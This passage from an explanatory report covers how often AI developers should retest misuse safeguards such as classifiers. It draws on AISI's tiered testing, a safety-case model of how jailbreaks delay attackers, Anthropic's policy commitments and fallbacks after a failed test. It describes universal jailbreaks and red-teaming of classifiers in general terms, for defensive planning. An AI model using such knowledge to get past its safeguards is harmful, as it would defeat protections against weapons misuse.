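AISI saves effort by testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, AISI moves on to tests that need more human work, which take another one to two weeks, and then if necessary to full expert red-teaming, which can take several weeks. AISI acknowledges that false negatives in a lower tier could be a problem. In the three-layer example, if an audit ran only after a golden-set alarm, it would never reveal a degradation that the golden set had missed. The number of live, hidden degradations would rise from 0.55 to 1.0. At least some broad tests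 should therefore run whatever the results of the narrow ones.

### When a deadline matters more than an average

Some harms take time to carry out, which gives the developer a deadline. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers, refusal training and account bans.

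The argument relies on a model of how much the safeguards slow people down:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer adds this to the time an attempt would otherwise take. If an attempt needs four weeks with an unprotected assistant and getting past the safeguards takes another eight, anyone who gives up before week 12 will not finish.

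The developer follows three policies. It deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards continuously, with red-teamers who have months to work and can search the internet, and even black markets, for new jailbreaks. If it predicts from the results that the risk will cross the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary and stands in for however long a real developer would need.

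A simulation of a sudden and complete failure tested whether a month is fast enough. Attempts start at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak appears. From then on, everyone makes progress as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. Over many runs, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, which leaves time for a one-month correction.

The same deadline gives a test interval for a developer who does not test continuously. The worst case is a failure that begins just after a test, so the whole interval counts rather than half of it:

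τ + r ≤ time until the risk crosses the threshold

With three months available and one month needed to respond, the tests can be at most two months apart. A quarterly audit would be too slow, even though its average delay, including the response, is only two and a half months. The calculation also assumes that the first test after a failure reveals it. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing partly because it is hard to estimate how risk changes between periodic tests.

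The three months come from example settings in what Clymer and colleagues describe as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, which seems optimistic. A widely shared jailbreak could well attract more people, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner. The researchers also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

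### What developers have promised

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that, before deploying a model, developers plan to reassess its safeguards regularly. Its five steps are to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan the regular assessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. AISI's summary of the steps gives no recommended interval.

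A capability test measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while a safeguard test measures whether the classifier would stop it from doing so. A promise to test every new model for dangerous capabilities therefore does not guarantee that anyone will retest the classifier.

Anthropic said in a May 2025 report that it would reassess at least once a year whether its ASL-3 safeguards were sufficient. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from using its models to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company would also monitor for changes such as newly public jailbreaks, leaked access keys and inconsistent protection between products. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case that the safeguards were sufficient, a named officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The same officer would review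 the safeguards before Anthropic released a substantially different model, put an existing model into a new product, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning.

This plan combines a schedule, event triggers and a response deadline. Even so, the gap on the contractors' platforms opened in the same month as the report. Those platforms may not have counted as products, in which case the promised consistency checks would not have covered them.

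The report also contains an estimate that resembles a PFDavg. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Full protection would then be missing for a fraction of up to 0.1 to 0.2 of the time, which would fall short of SIL 1. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. It also assumed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, so a weapons project that got help only one day in ten might well stall.

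Anthropic wrote that report under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", continual assessment of jailbreaks through red-teaming and bug bounties, and updates in its Risk Reports. These promises set a standard of performance, but the policy's summary of these protections gives no interval for retesting. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Risk Reports appear every three to six months, but the policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Regular reports also don't guarantee thorough testing. The February 2026 report, for example, missed the contractors' gap.

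Anthropic may now be able to test more often than it has promised. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that the company had met its goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants together. Anthropic had built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and judged the result itself. If automation made an audit a hundred times cheaper, the best interval in the cost formula would be ten times shorter.

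METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve company policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They say a company should check over time whether its protections still work, because attackers' methods can improve even if the model stays the same.

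Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept them. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not show that a company fails to retest its classifiers. They also do not cover later revisions, such as Anthropic's 2026 policy.

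### After a failed test

The developer should decide before a test how to respond to each result, because every day of debate after a failure delays the response. The first task is to protect users while engineers look for the cause. The right fallback depends on the kind of failure.

| Fallback | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | An update caused the failure | Loses the update's improvements |
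| Lower the threshold | Harmful items still score higher than most harmless ones | More false positives |
| Add a second classifier or human review | The second check catches what the first misses | Extra cost and delay |
| Block one topic, feature or route | The failure affects only that part of the service | Harmless users lose access to it |
| Withdraw the model | Nothing narrower is enough | Everybody loses access |

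Lowering the threshold is quick, but it can block more harmless requests. In the earlier example with invented scores, all scores fell by 0.7 and the miss rate rose from 5% to 17%. Lowering the threshold by 0.7 would restore both error rates exactly. If only the scores of harmful requests had fallen, the same change would restore the miss rate but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 5%. The service would then block about 500 harmless requests an hour instead of about 100.

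Repairing the classifier can be quick too. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic described using language models to write many variations of a reported jailbreak, then training a new classifier on them. When it trained on variations of the earlier half of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts and tested on the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the developer has to rerun the whole golden set, including its harmless items, before release.

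If repair is slow, the developer may have to restrict access. Clymer and colleagues treat this as an extreme measure for risks that better safeguards cannot reduce in time. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now replaced, Anthropic promised to reduce risk "promptly" whenever a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately. Companies sometimes hold models back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause was a general precaution, not a response to a failed classifier test.

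Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before deployment, as in a fire drill. A drill would show whether staff can restore the old version or close a route in the time the schedule assumes.

Next, the developer should look for harm already done. The period to review starts at the last test that would have revealed the failure, which may be much earlier than the last test the classifier passed. If an audit finds that a classifier misses requests in Swahili, and the previous audit to include Swahili was a year ago, the developer should review a year of traffic, even if the classifier passed an English golden set every day.

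The invented service handles 240,000 requests a day, or about 22 million in a quarter, which is too many for people to read. A repaired classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag more than 200,000 harmless requests among them. Reviewers could start with the requests that the repaired classifier flags and the old one passed, working down from the highest scores. Anthropic similarly had a model screen the contractors' exchanges before staff read any. After a review, the developer may ban accounts or, in the worst cases, report users to the authorities, as the hypothetical developer in the safety case does.

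None of this is possible if the developer has already deleted the records. A company that audits every 90 days but keeps traffic for only 30 will have lost the records for up to two-thirds of the period it needs to review. Keeping records for at least the longest test interval plus the response time would solve this, but storing users' conversations for a year or more clearly reduces their privacy. Anthropic finished an internal report in April 2026 on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

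The failure should also change the schedule. If the broader tests keep finding failures that the golden set missed, the golden set's coverage is lower than the developer assumed. The assumed rate of degradations, λ, may also be wrong. A developer who expects four a year has about a 5% chance of finding eight or more in a year, so eight would be a good reason to raise the estimate. Doubling λ shortens the best interval by about 30%.
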